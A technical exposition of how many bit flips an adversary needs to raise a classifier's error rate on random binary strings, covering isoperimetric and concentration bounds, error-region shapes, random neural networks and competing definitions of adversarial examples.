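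Sharper inequalities give a smaller constant that still holds for every n. Pinelis reports a theorem of Bentkus and Dzindzalieta that the tail of a normalised sum of random signs is at most 3.18 times the corresponding normal tail. Setting 3.18 times the normal tail equal to 1% lowers the constant from 1.52 to 1.37.

That theorem covers sums with arbitrary weights, while every bit here has the same weight. Serov and Zubkov (2012), in *A full proof of universal inequalities for the distribution function of the binomial law*, prove bounds that make use of this. For k + 1 ≤ n/2 and a fair coin, their upper bound is

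Pr[S ≤ k] ≤ Φ(−√(2nH)), where H = x ln(2x) + (1 − x) ln(2(1 − x)) and x = (k + 1)/n.

Because H is at least 2(x − 1/2)², the right-hand side is at most Φ((2k + 2 − n)/√n). An initial risk of 1% therefore requires k + 1 > n/2 − 1.1632√n, so 1.1632√n + 1 flips, rounded up, are enough for every n. This gives 38, 118 and 369 flips for the three lengths in the table, one more than the exact count in each case. For n ≥ 8, this bound is never worse than Hoeffding's.

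Serov and Zubkov also prove a lower bound, using the same expression with k in place of k + 1. Together, the two bounds narrow any percentile of S to two consecutive integers. For n = 1,000, they show without summing any binomial coefficients that the smallest integer k with Pr[S ≤ k] ≥ 1% is 463 or 464.

### Other initial error rates

The number of flips that raises the risk to one half depends only weakly on the classifier's initial risk. The following table gives this number for four initial risks.

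| Initial risk | Normal limit | Hoeffding bound, every n | Excess of Hoeffding | Exact count, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64√n | 1.07√n | 67% | 65 |
| 1% | 1.16√n | 1.52√n | 30% | 117 |
| 0.1% | 1.55√n | 1.86√n | 20% | 155 |
| One in a million | 2.38√n | 2.63√n | 11% | 238 |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million, a factor of 10,000, only doubles the number of flips. For strings of 10,000 bits, an attacker can still raise the more accurate classifier's error rate to one half by changing 2.4% of each string. The number of flips grows slowly because each tenfold reduction in μ adds the same amount to ln(1/μ), and taking the square root of that logarithm reduces the effect further. The number of flips would grow in proportion to n only if the error rate were exponentially small in n.

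Hoeffding's inequality becomes relatively more accurate as μ falls, because the factor of order 1/x that it omits matters less beside the rapidly shrinking e^(−x²/2). For moderate error rates such as 10%, the normal limit or the exact sum is much more informative.

### From 1% to 99%

Pushing the risk from 1% to 99% takes twice as many flips as pushing it from 1% to one half. Suppose the error region is a ball around 00…0 with measure 1%. Once it has expanded to measure 99%, the strings outside it form a ball around 11…1 with measure 1%. Swapping zeros and ones turns the expansion from one half to 99% into the expansion from 1% to one half run backwards, so both take the same number of flips.

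In the normal limit, the symmetry takes the form Φ⁻¹(0.99) = −Φ⁻¹(0.01), and the budget is 2.33√n. Hoeffding's inequality, applied once on each side of the middle, gives

r = √(n ln(1/μ)/2) + √(n ln(1/(1 − μ′))/2)

for any target μ′ of at least one half, which is 3.04√n for a target of 99%. The exact counts are 74 flips for 1,000 bits, 233 for 10,000 and 736 for 100,000. The middle figure is one less than twice 117 because the attacker rounds up to a whole flip once instead of twice.

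Raising the risk to 100% under a fixed limit per string takes far more flips. With n = 1,000 and errors that fill the interpolated ball, the string 11…1 is 537 flips away from the nearest error. The attacker would need a limit of 537 flips to reach an error from every string, although 74 are enough for 99% of them. A limit on the average number of flips avoids this problem, because the few distant strings add little to the average.

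### The average number of flips that makes every answer wrong

If the attacker's limit applies to the average over all strings, the budget that makes every answer wrong is the classifier's robustness. Diochnos and colleagues compute it from the risks at each fixed number of flips:

robustness = (1 − Risk₀) + (1 − Risk₁) + (1 − Risk₂) + …

This holds because a string at distance D from the error region E lies outside the expansions of E by 0, 1, …, D − 1 flips and inside all larger ones, so it adds its probability to D terms of the sum. In the four-bit case, the expansions leave out 14, 8, 2 and 0 of the 16 strings, so the sum is (14 + 8 + 2)/16 = 1.5, which matches the average computed directly.

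Replacing every risk by its lower bound can only increase the sum, so

robustness ≤ Σ (1 − BSize(k + r, λ)), summed over r = 0, 1, 2, ….

The terms are zero once the interpolated ball fills the hypercube. For the four-bit error region, the resulting upper bound is 1.77 flips, while the true value is 1.5. For an initial risk of 1%, the upper bound on the average number of flips is 37.3 for 1,000 bits, 117.0 for 10,000 and 368.9 for 100,000.

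For large n the sum turns into an integral over the normal distribution. With r = s√n and z = −Φ⁻¹(μ), the limit is

√n · ∫₀^∞ (1 − Φ(2s − z)) ds = (√n/2) · (zΦ(z) + φ(z)),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. For μ = 1%, z is 2.326, zΦ(z) is 2.303 and φ(z) is 0.027. The average is therefore 1.165√n, barely more than the 1.163√n that brings the risk to one half.

### Why the two budgets nearly agree

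The risk reaches one half when the budget equals the median distance from a random string to the error region. The average budget needed to make every answer wrong is the mean of the same distances. For a ball around 00…0, the distance is the number of ones in the string minus the radius of the ball, or zero if the string is inside the ball. The number of ones is distributed symmetrically around n/2, so its mean and median are equal, and subtracting the radius shifts both by the same amount.

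Only the strings inside the ball break the symmetry, because their distance is zero instead of negative. They make up 1% of the hypercube, and most of them lie close to the ball's surface. Counting their distances as zero raises the mean by 0.0017√n, which is less than a fifth of a flip for 10,000 bits.

The median and mean number of flips agree less closely as the initial risk grows. At an initial risk of 10%, the median is 0.64√n and the mean is 0.66√n. At 50%, the median is zero because the risk is already one half, but the attacker still needs about 0.20√n flips on average to make every answer wrong.

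*Adversarial Spheres* (2018), an earlier version of the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, also treats the mean distance as roughly the perturbation size at which half the inputs can be misclassified. It does so for a different reason, which is that the distances in the trained networks it examines are tightly concentrated around their mean. The distances to a 1% ball in the hypercube are fairly spread out. With n = 10,000, their mean is 117 flips and their standard deviation is about 50, and one string in a hundred is more than 230 flips away. For the ball, the mean distance is close to the number of flips that raises the risk to one half because the distances are spread roughly symmetrically around their mean.

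The average distance also has the same form in both settings. For a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, *Adversarial Spheres* gives the largest possible average distance to an error region of measure μ as approximately Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. On the hypercube it is approximately Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)√n/2 flips when μ is small. Both distances fall as 1/√n relative to the size of the space. The number of flips still grows with n because the largest distance in the hypercube is n, while the sphere's radius stays fixed.

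### The published formula and figures

Diochnos and colleagues state the limiting bound on robustness as

Φ⁻¹(μ)√n/2 + μ√(πn/8).

The first term of the printed formula has the wrong sign. For μ below one half, Φ⁻¹(μ) is negative, so at μ = 1% the formula gives an average of −1.157√n flips. It should begin with −Φ⁻¹(μ), because the leading term in the proof is n/2 − k, and k lies below n/2 by −Φ⁻¹(μ)√n/2. The error appears in Corollary 4.12 of the full paper and in Corollary 4.7 of the conference version by Diochnos and colleagues. It doesn't affect their numerical example, since the correct sign gives 1.163√n + 0.006√n = 1.169√n, which they round to 1.17√n.

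The second term is an upper bound on the correction for strings already inside the error region. At μ = 1% the correction is actually 0.0017√n, so the formula gives slightly more than the integral, which is 1.165√n. The corresponding bound that holds for every n is √(n ln(1/μ)/2) + μ√(n/2), or 1.53√n at μ = 1%.

Diochnos and colleagues summarise their figures for an initial risk of 1% as follows.

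| Attacker's goal | Direct calculation for n = 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 | Limit for large n | Every n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the risk to 99% | ≈ 2.34√n | < 2.34√n | < 3.04√n |
| Raise the risk to 50% | ≈ 1.17√n | < 1.17√n | < 1.52√n |
| Make every answer wrong, with a limit on the average | ≈ 1.17√n | < 1.17√n | < 1.53√n |

The exact count for one half is 1.170√n at n = 1,000 and 1.164√n at n = 100,000. The average is at most 1.18√n at n = 1,000, a little above the rounded figure in the table, because the attacker cannot flip a fraction of a bit. Using whole flips adds about half a flip to the average at any length, so its effect on the constant disappears as n grows. The larger constants in the last column come from Hoeffding's inequality. With the bounds of Serov and Zubkov, the first two entries in that column could be 2.327√n + 2 and 1.164√n + 1, each rounded up to a whole flip.

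## What does concentration of measure prove without the exact inequality?

Concentration of measure means that almost all points of a high-dimensional space lie close to any set that is not too small. It gives a √n bound on the number of flips without Harper's theorem and without identifying the error region that is hardest to reach. The constant is larger, with 2.11√n flips to raise the risk from 1% to one half, compared with 1.163√n from isoperimetry, but the argument also works for biased bits, larger alphabets and many spaces whose extremal sets nobody knows.

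### Bounding the distance to the nearest error

Let f(x) be the Hamming distance from a string x to the error region E. Flipping one bit of x moves it one step, so f changes by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality applies to every function with this property. If a is the mean of f over random strings, then for every b ≥ 0

Pr[f ≤ a − b] ≤ e^(−2b²/n) and Pr[f ≥ a + b] ≤ e^(−2b²/n).

To prove it, we reveal the bits of x one at a time and track the expected value of f given the bits revealed so far. This expectation starts at a and ends at f(x). Since f changes by at most 1 when one bit changes, the two possible values of each new bit lead to expectations at most 1 apart. Each step therefore multiplies the average of e^(t(f − a)) by at most e^(t²/8), the factor from Hoeffding's inequality for a coin toss. After n steps the average is at most e^(nt²/8), and choosing t = 4b/n gives the upper tail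 bound. Applying the same argument to −f gives the lower tail bound.

We first use the lower tail to bound the mean, as Mahloujifar and colleagues do. The distance f is zero exactly on E, so Pr[f ≤ 0] = μ. Setting b = a gives μ ≤ e^(−2a²/n), and hence

a ≤ √(n ln(1/μ)/2).

The mean of f is the classifier's robustness, so this already bounds the average number of flips from above. For the error region {0000, 0001} on four-bit inputs, the bound is 2.04 flips, while the true average is 1.5.

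The upper tail then shows how many strings can lie much further away than the mean. At most half of them have f ≥ a + √(n ln 2/2), so

r = √(n ln(1/μ)/2) + √(n ln 2/2)

flips, rounded up, raise the risk to at least one half. For μ = 1% the two terms are 1.517√n and 0.589√n, or 2.106√n together. For 10,000 bits this is 211 flips.

### Where the proof loses and where it does not

The constants for an initial risk of 1% compare as follows.

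| Method | Risk to one half | Risk to 99% | Average flips to make every answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isoperimetry, limit for large n | 1.163√n | 2.326√n | 1.165√n |
| Isoperimetry with Hoeffding, every n | 1.517√n | 3.035√n | 1.525√n |
| McDiarmid, every n | 2.106√n | 3.035√n | 1.517√n |

Concentration gives a good bound on the average because both finite-n methods use the same tail estimate. In the isoperimetric method, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the surface of a ball of measure μ is within √(n ln(1/μ)/2) flips of the middle layer. McDiarmid's inequality directly gives the same bound on the mean distance to any error region. The isoperimetric calculation must also correct for strings already inside the ball, which adds 0.007√n.

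The bound for one half is worse because it concerns the median distance, while McDiarmid's inequality controls deviations from the mean. For a ball the two nearly coincide, so the isoperimetric bound needs no extra flips for the difference. Without knowing the shape of E, we have to allow for a median above the mean, which accounts for the extra 0.589√n. A variance bound reduces this term slightly. The standard deviation of f is at most √n/2, and a median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, so 2.02√n flips are enough.

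For a target of 99%, both finite-n methods need a second tail estimate anyway, and their formulas are then identical.

### Biased bits and larger alphabets

The proof of McDiarmid's inequality requires the bits to be independent but not fair. It therefore covers every product distribution, where each of n positions takes its value independently, from any alphabet and with its own probabilities. The Hamming distance then counts replaced symbols. In the email example, each word can have its own frequency, and a position can record one of 26 letters instead of a yes or no. The bounds of 1.517√n and 2.106√n changes still hold.

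For an error region of measure ε and a target risk of 1 − δ, the two tail estimates give √(n ln(1/ε)/2) + √(n ln(1/δ)/2) changes. This sum is at most √(n ln(1/(εδ))), which is also what an inequality of Talagrand gives. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, describe this order of growth as optimal and trace the result to several earlier proofs, including McDiarmid's of 1989 and Talagrand's of 1995. (They also give an algorithm that finds the changes.)

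A larger alphabet does not change the √n rate. If each letter is uniformly random from an alphabet of even size, we can label half the letters 0 and the other half 1. An error region that forms a Hamming ball in these new bits is exactly as hard to reach as the ball in the hypercube. Strongly biased positions are easier to attack than the general bound suggests. If every bit is 1 with probability 1%, the standard deviation of f is at most 0.1√n instead of 0.5√n, but McDiarmid's inequality gives the same bound as for unbiased bits.

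The changes can also have different weights. If replacing symbol i has weight αᵢ and the squares of these weights add up to n, the same bound applies to the total weight of the changes instead of their number.

Concentration of measure can fail when the input bits are not independent. Suppose the input is 00…0 with probability 99% and 11…1 with probability 1%, and the classifier errs only on 11…1. Its initial risk is 1%, but an attacker who receives 00…0 has to flip all n bits to cause an error.

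Mahloujifar and colleagues also apply the product bound to poisoning, an attack on the training data instead of the input. A training set of m independent examples is a string of m symbols, each a labelled example. Suppose a deterministic learning algorithm produces a bad classifier, for instance one that mislabels a particular input, with probability δ over the choice of training set. An attacker who sees the whole set can raise this probability to 1 − γ by replacing at most √(m ln(1/(δγ))) examples with other correctly labelled ones. For m = 10,000 and δ = γ = 1%, this is about 303 examples. Etesami and colleagues point out that the result does not contradict known defences against poisoning. Those defences limit the classifier's overall error rate, whereas this attack makes a specific bad outcome more likely. The √m rate also requires that the bad outcome isn't too rare, because the bound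 grows in proportion to m if δ shrinks exponentially with m.

### A theorem for every concentrated space

Mahloujifar and colleagues replace the hypercube with any space that has a distance and a probability distribution. They describe its geometry by the concentration function α(b), the largest share of the space that can remain outside the b-expansion of a set of measure at least one half. Their theorem has two stages:

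- If the error region has measure ε > α(b₁), a budget of b₁ raises the risk above one half.
- If also α(b₂) ≤ γ, a budget of b₁ + b₂ raises the risk to at least 1 − γ.

The first stage follows by contradiction. Suppose the b₁-expansion of E has measure at most one half. The set S of points outside it then has measure at least one half, so the b₁-expansion of S leaves out at most α(b₁) of the space. That is less than ε, so some point of E lies within b₁ of a point in S. This is impossible, because every point in S is further than b₁ from E. The b₁-expansion of E therefore fills more than half the space, and the second stage applies the definition of α to it.

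This argument gives the same constants as direct isoperimetry if we use the exact concentration function. On the hypercube, Harper's theorem gives that function, and α(s√n) tends to 1 − Φ(2s) as n grows. The first stage then takes 1.163√n flips, and both stages together take 2.33√n. If we instead bound α with McDiarmid's inequality, each stage takes 2.106√n flips. The total for a target of 99% is then 4.21√n, compared with 3.035√n if we apply McDiarmid's inequality to E directly.

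A normal Lévy family is a sequence of spaces of growing dimension n for which

α(b) ≤ k₁e^(−k₂b²n),

with constants k₁ and k₂ that do not depend on n. This form assumes that we scale distances so that a typical one is about 1. The theorem then gives a budget of √(ln(k₁/ε)/(k₂n)) for one half, and a further √(ln(k₁/γ)/(k₂n)) for 1 − γ. Counting flips instead of fractions of the string multiplies both by n, so 1/√n becomes √n. Product distributions under Hamming distance are one such family. The list in Mahloujifar and colleagues also contains spheres, Gaussian distributions, the solid cube and ball, rotations, and permutations, whose positions are not independent.

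Their printed theorem for the second target puts both logarithms under a single square root, which gives too small a budget. Standard Gaussian inputs, with k₁ = k₂ = 1/2 and unrescaled distances, provide a counterexample. For ε = γ = 1%, the printed formula gives a budget of 3.96, but expanding a half-space of measure 1% by that distance increases its measure to only about 95%. Their proof uses the sum of two square roots, which gives a sufficient budget of 5.59 here.

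The same paper introduces target-error robustness, the smallest average perturbation that brings the error rate to a chosen level. The average is smallest when only the inputs closest to the error region are perturbed. On the hypercube, raising the error rate from μ = 1% to one half takes at most about 0.38√n flips, averaged over all strings. That is a third of the average needed to make every answer wrong.

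### Spheres and Gaussian inputs

On a sphere, the error region that is hardest to reach is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a plane. Gilmer and colleagues take this from a 1977 result of Figiel, Lindenstrauss and Milman and calculate the size of the cap with a normal approximation. Each coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in n dimensions is approximately normal with standard deviation 1/√n, so a cap of measure 1% begins only about 2.33/√n above the equator. In 500 dimensions this height is 0.10, while a 1% cap on an ordinary sphere in three dimensions begins at 0.98. Most points lie near the equator in high dimensions, so they also lie near the cap.

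Gilmer and colleagues compared this limit with 60 neural networks for their concentric-spheres task, with three architectures and five training-set sizes. When a network's error rate was large enough to measure, the average distance to the nearest error their attack found was close to the maximum possible for that error rate.

Explicit bounds for every dimension have larger constants here too. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) bounds the average distance along the surface of a unit sphere in p dimensions by

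(√(2 ln(1/μ)) + √(π/2))/√(p − 1).

At μ = 1%, this is 4.29/√(p − 1), nearly twice the cap value. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) needs only the second stage of the general argument. If one class covers at most half of the sphere, the points outside it cover at least half, so their expansion is at least as large as a half-sphere's.

If a set A has probability Φ(a) under the standard Gaussian distribution, its expansion by a Euclidean distance η has probability at least Φ(a + η), whatever the number of dimensions. Half-spaces attain this bound. *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models* (2020) credits the inequality to Borell (1975) and to Sudakov and Tsirelson (1978).

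In the limit of large n, Harper's theorem becomes the Gaussian inequality on a line, so an error region of measure Φ(a) expands to at least Φ(a + 2s) after s√n flips. This is because the number of ones is approximately normal, and s√n flips move it by up to 2s standard deviations. If the string is split into d blocks, with a count of ones for each, the limit of Harper's theorem is weaker than the Gaussian inequality in d dimensions, because the number of flips limits the sum of the changes in the counts instead of the straight-line distance.

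The three spaces compare as follows for an initial risk of 1% and large n.

| Inputs | Typical distance between two inputs | Budget for a risk of one half | Budget as a share of that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform n-bit strings | n/2 flips | 1.163√n flips | 2.33/√n |
| Unit sphere in n dimensions | 1.41 | 2.33/√n | 1.64/√n |
| Standard Gaussian in n dimensions | 1.41√n | 2.33 | 1.64/√n |

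*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) applies the Gaussian inequality to data that a generative model produces from random Gaussian vectors. It counts an attack as successful if the classifier's answer changes, whether or not the new answer is wrong. With two equally likely classes, a perturbation of length η in the Gaussian space can change the answer for at least a fraction 2Φ(η) − 1 of inputs. At least half of all inputs are therefore within 0.67 of the other class, although a typical vector in 100 dimensions has length 10. If the generative model stretches distances by at most a factor L, the bound for the generated data is 0.67L.

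Fawzi and colleagues also show that different classifiers share adversarial perturbations. Suppose two classifiers disagree on at most 1% of inputs and neither assigns more than 49% of inputs to any one class. If the generative model does not stretch distances, then for at least 81% of inputs, some perturbation of length 2 changes both classifiers' answers.

### Random networks and the rotation group

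In the preceding results, the input is random and the classifier is arbitrary. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) instead fixes the input and draws the network's weights at random. The first layer's weights must have a distribution that rotation doesn't change, as independent Gaussian weights of equal variance do. Rotating the input then has the same effect as rotating those weights, so the fixed input behaves like a random point among all its rotated copies.

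Suppose the network's activation functions are odd (σ(−x) = −σ(x)) and its decision is the sign of its output. Negating the input then reverses the decision. In an even number of dimensions d, negation is a rotation, so each decision covers half of the input's rotated copies, apart from ties. Concentration on the group of rotations implies that almost every copy is close to both halves. For an input that is a single vector, Daniely's theorem gives an adversarial example at a distance of at most τ/√(d − 2) times the input's length, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), unless the output is exactly zero. For d = 10,000 and a probability of 99%, this is a change of about 13%. A second theorem covers convolutional networks of constant depth with ReLU activations, which replace negative values with zero, but the perturbation is larger by a factor of order log d.

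Daniely derives the expansion of a set A of rotations from the concentration of a truncated distance function, with the bound

measure of the ε-expansion of A ≥ 1 − e^(−(d − 2)ε²μ(A)²/8).

This is enough for sets of measure one half, but the factor μ(A)² makes it weak for small sets. Expanding a set from measure 1% to one half would require ε = 235/√(d − 2). Applying the same concentration inequality to the untruncated distance, first for its mean and then for its upper tail, lowers ε to 8.4/√(d − 2).

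## When is the bound reached, and when are far fewer flips enough?

The number of flips the attacker needs reaches the bound when the errors form a Hamming ball. If the same number of errors is spread evenly over the hypercube, a single flip can be enough.

### A classifier that meets the bound

Suppose the ground truth labels a 1,000-bit string 0 if it has at most 463 ones and 1 otherwise. A classifier that always outputs 1 is wrong exactly on the ball of radius 463 around 00…0, which contains 1.046% of all strings. A string with k > 463 ones is k − 463 flips from the nearest error.

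The risk after r flips is therefore exactly the probability that a random string has at most 463 + r ones. This is 48.7% for r = 36 and 51.3% for r = 37. The attacker therefore needs 37 flips, which equals the isoperimetric upper bound for an initial risk of 1%.

The same error region is possible for every ground truth c, because a classifier can agree with c outside the ball and give a different label inside it. Restricting the ground truth to simple rules therefore can't improve the bound unless we also restrict the classifier.

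The constant 1.163 can't be lowered for long strings either, because a ball of measure 1% attains it. Diochnos and colleagues calculated their figures for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 bits using balls as error regions, so those figures also apply to particular classifiers.

### Three error regions of the same size

For n = 127, a ball-like region, a subcube and an error-correcting code can each contain exactly 1/128 of all strings, or 0.78%.

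| Error region | Risk after 1 flip | Risk after 3 flips | Flips for a risk of one half | Flips for a risk of 100% | Average distance to an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball plus part of the next layer | 1.3% | 3.0% | 14 | 77 | about 14 |
| Subcube with 7 fixed bits | 6.25% | 50% | 3 | 7 | 3.5 |
| Perfect Hamming code | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |

The region consists of the ball of radius 49 and the first 37% of layer 50 in the simplicial order, so it ends about 2.4 standard deviations below the middle of the hypercube. After 13 flips, the expanded region fills the ball of radius 63, which is exactly half of the hypercube, except for part of the ball's outermost layer, so the risk is about 46%. The fourteenth flip raises the risk to about 53%.

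Suppose the ground truth labels a string 1 only if its first seven bits are all 1 (a monotone conjunction), and the classifier always outputs 0. The errors then form a subcube, and the distance from a string to the nearest error is the number of zeros among its first seven bits. Half of all strings have at most three such zeros, so three flips raise the risk to exactly one half. The other 120 bits don't affect the distance, so the number of flips stays at three however many bits we add.

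**The Hamming code.** We number the positions in a string from 1 to 127 and write each number in binary with seven digits. We then add the numbers of the positions that hold a 1, digit by digit without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. The string belongs to the code if the result is 0000000. The same number of strings gives each of the 128 possible results, so the code contains 1/128 of all strings.

If the result is some other number p, flipping the bit at position p makes the result zero. For example, a string with ones only at positions 3 and 5 gives 0000011 + 0000101 = 0000110, which is 6, so flipping bit 6 produces a member of the code. Every string outside the code is therefore one flip away from an error.

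One flip can multiply the size of an error region by at most n + 1, which is 128 here, because each string has n neighbours. The code reaches this limit because its members are at least three flips apart, so no string is adjacent to two of them.

The differences grow with the length of the strings. At n = 10,000, a ball with the same share of errors needs about 121 flips, while the subcube still needs three. If the same code, applied to the first 127 bits alone, determines the errors, one flip is still enough.

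The attacker needs an intermediate number of flips, about 1.163√m, if the error region depends on only m of the n bits and forms a ball of measure 1% in those bits. If an email filter's mistakes depend on only 100 of 10,000 words, the attacker therefore needs at most about 12 changes, although the general bound for 10,000 words is 117.

### Errors scattered at random

Random errors are almost as easy to reach as errors carefully arranged using the Hamming code. Suppose each 1,000-bit string is independently an error with probability 1%. A string is safe from every attack of at most one flip only if it and its 1,000 neighbours are all free of errors, which has probability 0.99^1001, or about 0.004%.

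With two flips, the attacker can choose among 500,501 strings. The probability that none of them is an error is about 10^−2185, while the hypercube has only about 10^301 strings, so almost certainly, every string is within two flips of an error.

Making errors rarer gives little protection if they are scattered. If one string in a million is misclassified, one flip raises the risk to 0.1%, two flips raise it to 39%, and three reach an error from practically every string. If the errors instead formed a ball of the same measure, it would take about 75 flips to raise the risk to one half.

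### How far random networks are from changing their answer

Neural networks lie somewhere between lookup tables filled in at random and majority votes, and finding out where takes theory and experiment. Most work on binary inputs measures the distance from a string to the nearest string that the network labels differently, though the different label is not necessarily an error.

For a correctly classified string, the nearest error is at least as far away as the nearest string where either the classifier's answer or the correct label changes. For an untrained network, the distance to an error means little on its own, because it typically disagrees with an unrelated ground truth on about half of all strings before any attack.

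*Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2018) studies networks with independent normal weights and biases, as at the start of training. The network maps a string x of n bits, each written as −1 or 1, to a number φ(x), whose sign is the label. When the layers are very wide, the outputs for different strings are jointly normal, and the correlation between two outputs depends only on the Hamming distance between their strings. For ReLU networks, flipping h bits lowers this correlation from 1 to no less than about 1 − 2h/n.

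Strings a few flips apart therefore nearly always have the same label, but the number of strings within reach grows quickly with h. De Palma and colleagues calculated the distance at which the expected number of differently labelled strings stops tending to zero and starts growing without limit. This distance is proportional to |φ(x)|, and its average is at least

√(n/(2π ln n)).

For 10,000 bits, the formula gives about 13 flips. A few unusual networks could account for the growth in the expected number of differently labelled strings at that distance, so the growth alone does not prove that a typical network has such a string.

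Simulations support the formula. The networks had two hidden layers of n neurons each, and a greedy search always flipped the bit that moved the output furthest towards zero. The fitted constant was 0.405, compared with a theoretical value of 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. For short strings, greedy and exhaustive searches found similar distances.

For a majority vote, the average distance to a change of label is about √(n/(2π)), or 40 flips for 10,000 bits. By Harper's theorem, no classifier with two equally large classes can have a much larger average distance. This figure is not a strict limit for random networks, because their classes are often unequal in size. The random network's average distance is smaller than the majority vote's by a factor of about √(ln n), which is 3 for 10,000 bits.

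A single neuron shows where this factor comes from. In a majority vote, every bit has the same weight, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing which ones to flip. If the weights are instead independent and normally distributed, the attacker can flip the bits with the largest weights. Up to logarithmic factors, this takes √n flips, and the largest √n weights are roughly √(ln n) times the standard deviation. Dividing the typical size of the output by the change per flip gives √(n/(2π ln n)) again.

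Random flips are much less effective than well-chosen ones. De Palma and colleagues proved that the average number of random flips needed to change the label grows in proportion to n, and in their simulations it was about n/3. By comparison, a classifier that assigns each label by coin toss changes its answer after one well-chosen flip or two random ones, on average.

### What training changes

De Palma and colleagues also trained 400 networks to decide whether a handwritten MNIST digit is odd or even, with each image converted to 784 black-or-white pixels. The networks classified 98.8% of the test images correctly. For uniformly random strings, the average distance to a change of label stayed close to the 4.33 flips measured for untrained networks. For test images, the average was 10.47 flips when the network classified the image correctly and 2.30 when it didn't.

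These last two figures measure different things for an attacker. If an image is classified correctly, changing the classifier's answer causes an error as long as the digit stays the same. A misclassified image is already in the error region, and changing the answer corrects it.

*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks* (De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd, 2020) extends the theory to real-valued inputs and convolutional networks. It proves that the distance to the classification boundary, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates, is at least of order √n, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the growth rate of the upper bounds from concentration of measure.

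The guarantee is weak at practical lengths. For a fully connected network with 10,000 inputs of size 1, their formula rules out a change of label with probability one half only up to a distance of 0.32, while flipping a single bit from −1 to 1 moves the input by 2. Even with a million inputs, the guaranteed distance is only 1.9. They note that the constant is not sharp, and their experiments agree much more closely with the growth rate. Training left the measured distance to a change of label almost unchanged on MNIST but reduced it by a factor of about three on CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs.

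### Networks that one flip can change

The activation function can matter more than the number of bits. Jonasson, Steif and Zetterqvist (2023), in *Noise Sensitivity and Stability of Deep Neural Networks for Binary Classification*, considered random networks whose neurons output only the sign of their weighted sum. If two strings differ in a fraction v of their bits, a neuron gives different outputs for them with probability

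g(v) = (2/π) arctan √(v/(1 − v)).

For small v, this is about 0.64√v, which is far larger than v, so the difference grows rapidly from layer to layer. One flipped bit out of 10,000 changes about 0.6% of the neurons in the first layer, 5% in the second, 14% in the third and 25% in the fourth. The fraction approaches one half in later layers.

Jonasson and colleagues proved that if a network's depth grows faster than log n and its output rule reverses its answer when all its inputs are reversed, then about half of all strings k flips away from an input have the other label, even for k = 1. Such a network's label is as easy to change as a random lookup table's. A network with a fixed number of layers and a stable output rule is noise stable, which means that flipping a small random fraction of the bits rarely changes the label.

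Jonasson (2026) proved in *Annealed correlation and quenched noise sensitivity in biased deep neural networks* that this sensitivity persists when a random constant, or bias, is added to every neuron, for depths that grow faster than log log n, up to a limit exponential in √n. With biases, the fraction of neurons that differ settles at a value below one half. If the biases vary as much as the weighted sums, this value is about 0.21, which is also the probability that a given single flip changes the label. The labels of different strings remain correlated only because each random network tends to assign one label more often than the other.

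Spiking networks, whose neurons accumulate input over time and fire when it passes a threshold, are more stable. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (Araya, Datres and Kutyniok, 2025) shows that wide random spiking networks keep their answer with high probability when up to order √n bits change. In the paper's experiments, training tended to increase this stability. The high-probability result holds for a change fixed before the weights are drawn, but an attacker can search all changes of that size after seeing the network.

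### What an error rate alone can establish

If a classifier errs on 1% of uniformly random 10,000-bit strings, an attacker may need anywhere from one flip to 117 to raise its risk to one half. The isoperimetric theorem therefore gives only an upper bound on robustness. To show that a particular classifier withstands even one flip, a defender must know something about where its errors lie.

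## Does the count depend on what is called an adversarial example?

The number of flips depends on the definition of an adversarial example, because researchers compare the classifier's answer on an altered string x′ with one of three labels. Diochnos and colleagues distinguish the following tests.

| Definition | The attack succeeds if | What a tester has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The correct label of the altered string |
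| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | Only the classifier |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | The correct label of the original string |

Szegedy et al. and Fawzi et al. used the prediction-change test. The corrupted-instance test comes from research on damaged data, where the classifier receives x′ but has to recover the label of x. The error-region test is the hardest of the three to carry out because it requires c(x′), the correct label of the altered input, and an ordinary test set contains correct labels only for its original inputs. Diochnos et al. accept the other two tests as ways to estimate the risk when c(x′) is unknown, but not as definitions of it.

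### When the three tests agree

If the classifier labels the original string correctly, then h(x) = c(x), and the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions are equivalent. If the flips don't change the correct label, then c(x) = c(x′), and the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions are equivalent. All three agree when both conditions hold. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) argues that both conditions nearly hold for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, so the choice of definition makes little difference in practice.

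The definition of an adversarial example makes a large difference in the four-bit case, where the classifier always outputs 1 and the ground truth depends on the first three bits. Below are the risks after one flip for this case and for the version that swaps the classifier and the ground truth.

| Definition | Classifier always outputs 1 | Ground truth is always 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Error region | 50% | 50% |
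| Prediction change | 0% | 50% |
| Corrupted instance | 12.5% | 50% |
| Strict hybrid | 0% | 37.5% |

In the first column, no attack can change the classifier's answer, because it gives the same answer for every input. The corrupted-instance risk stays at 12.5% however many bits the attacker flips, because the classifier is wrong about the original label only for 0000 and 0001.

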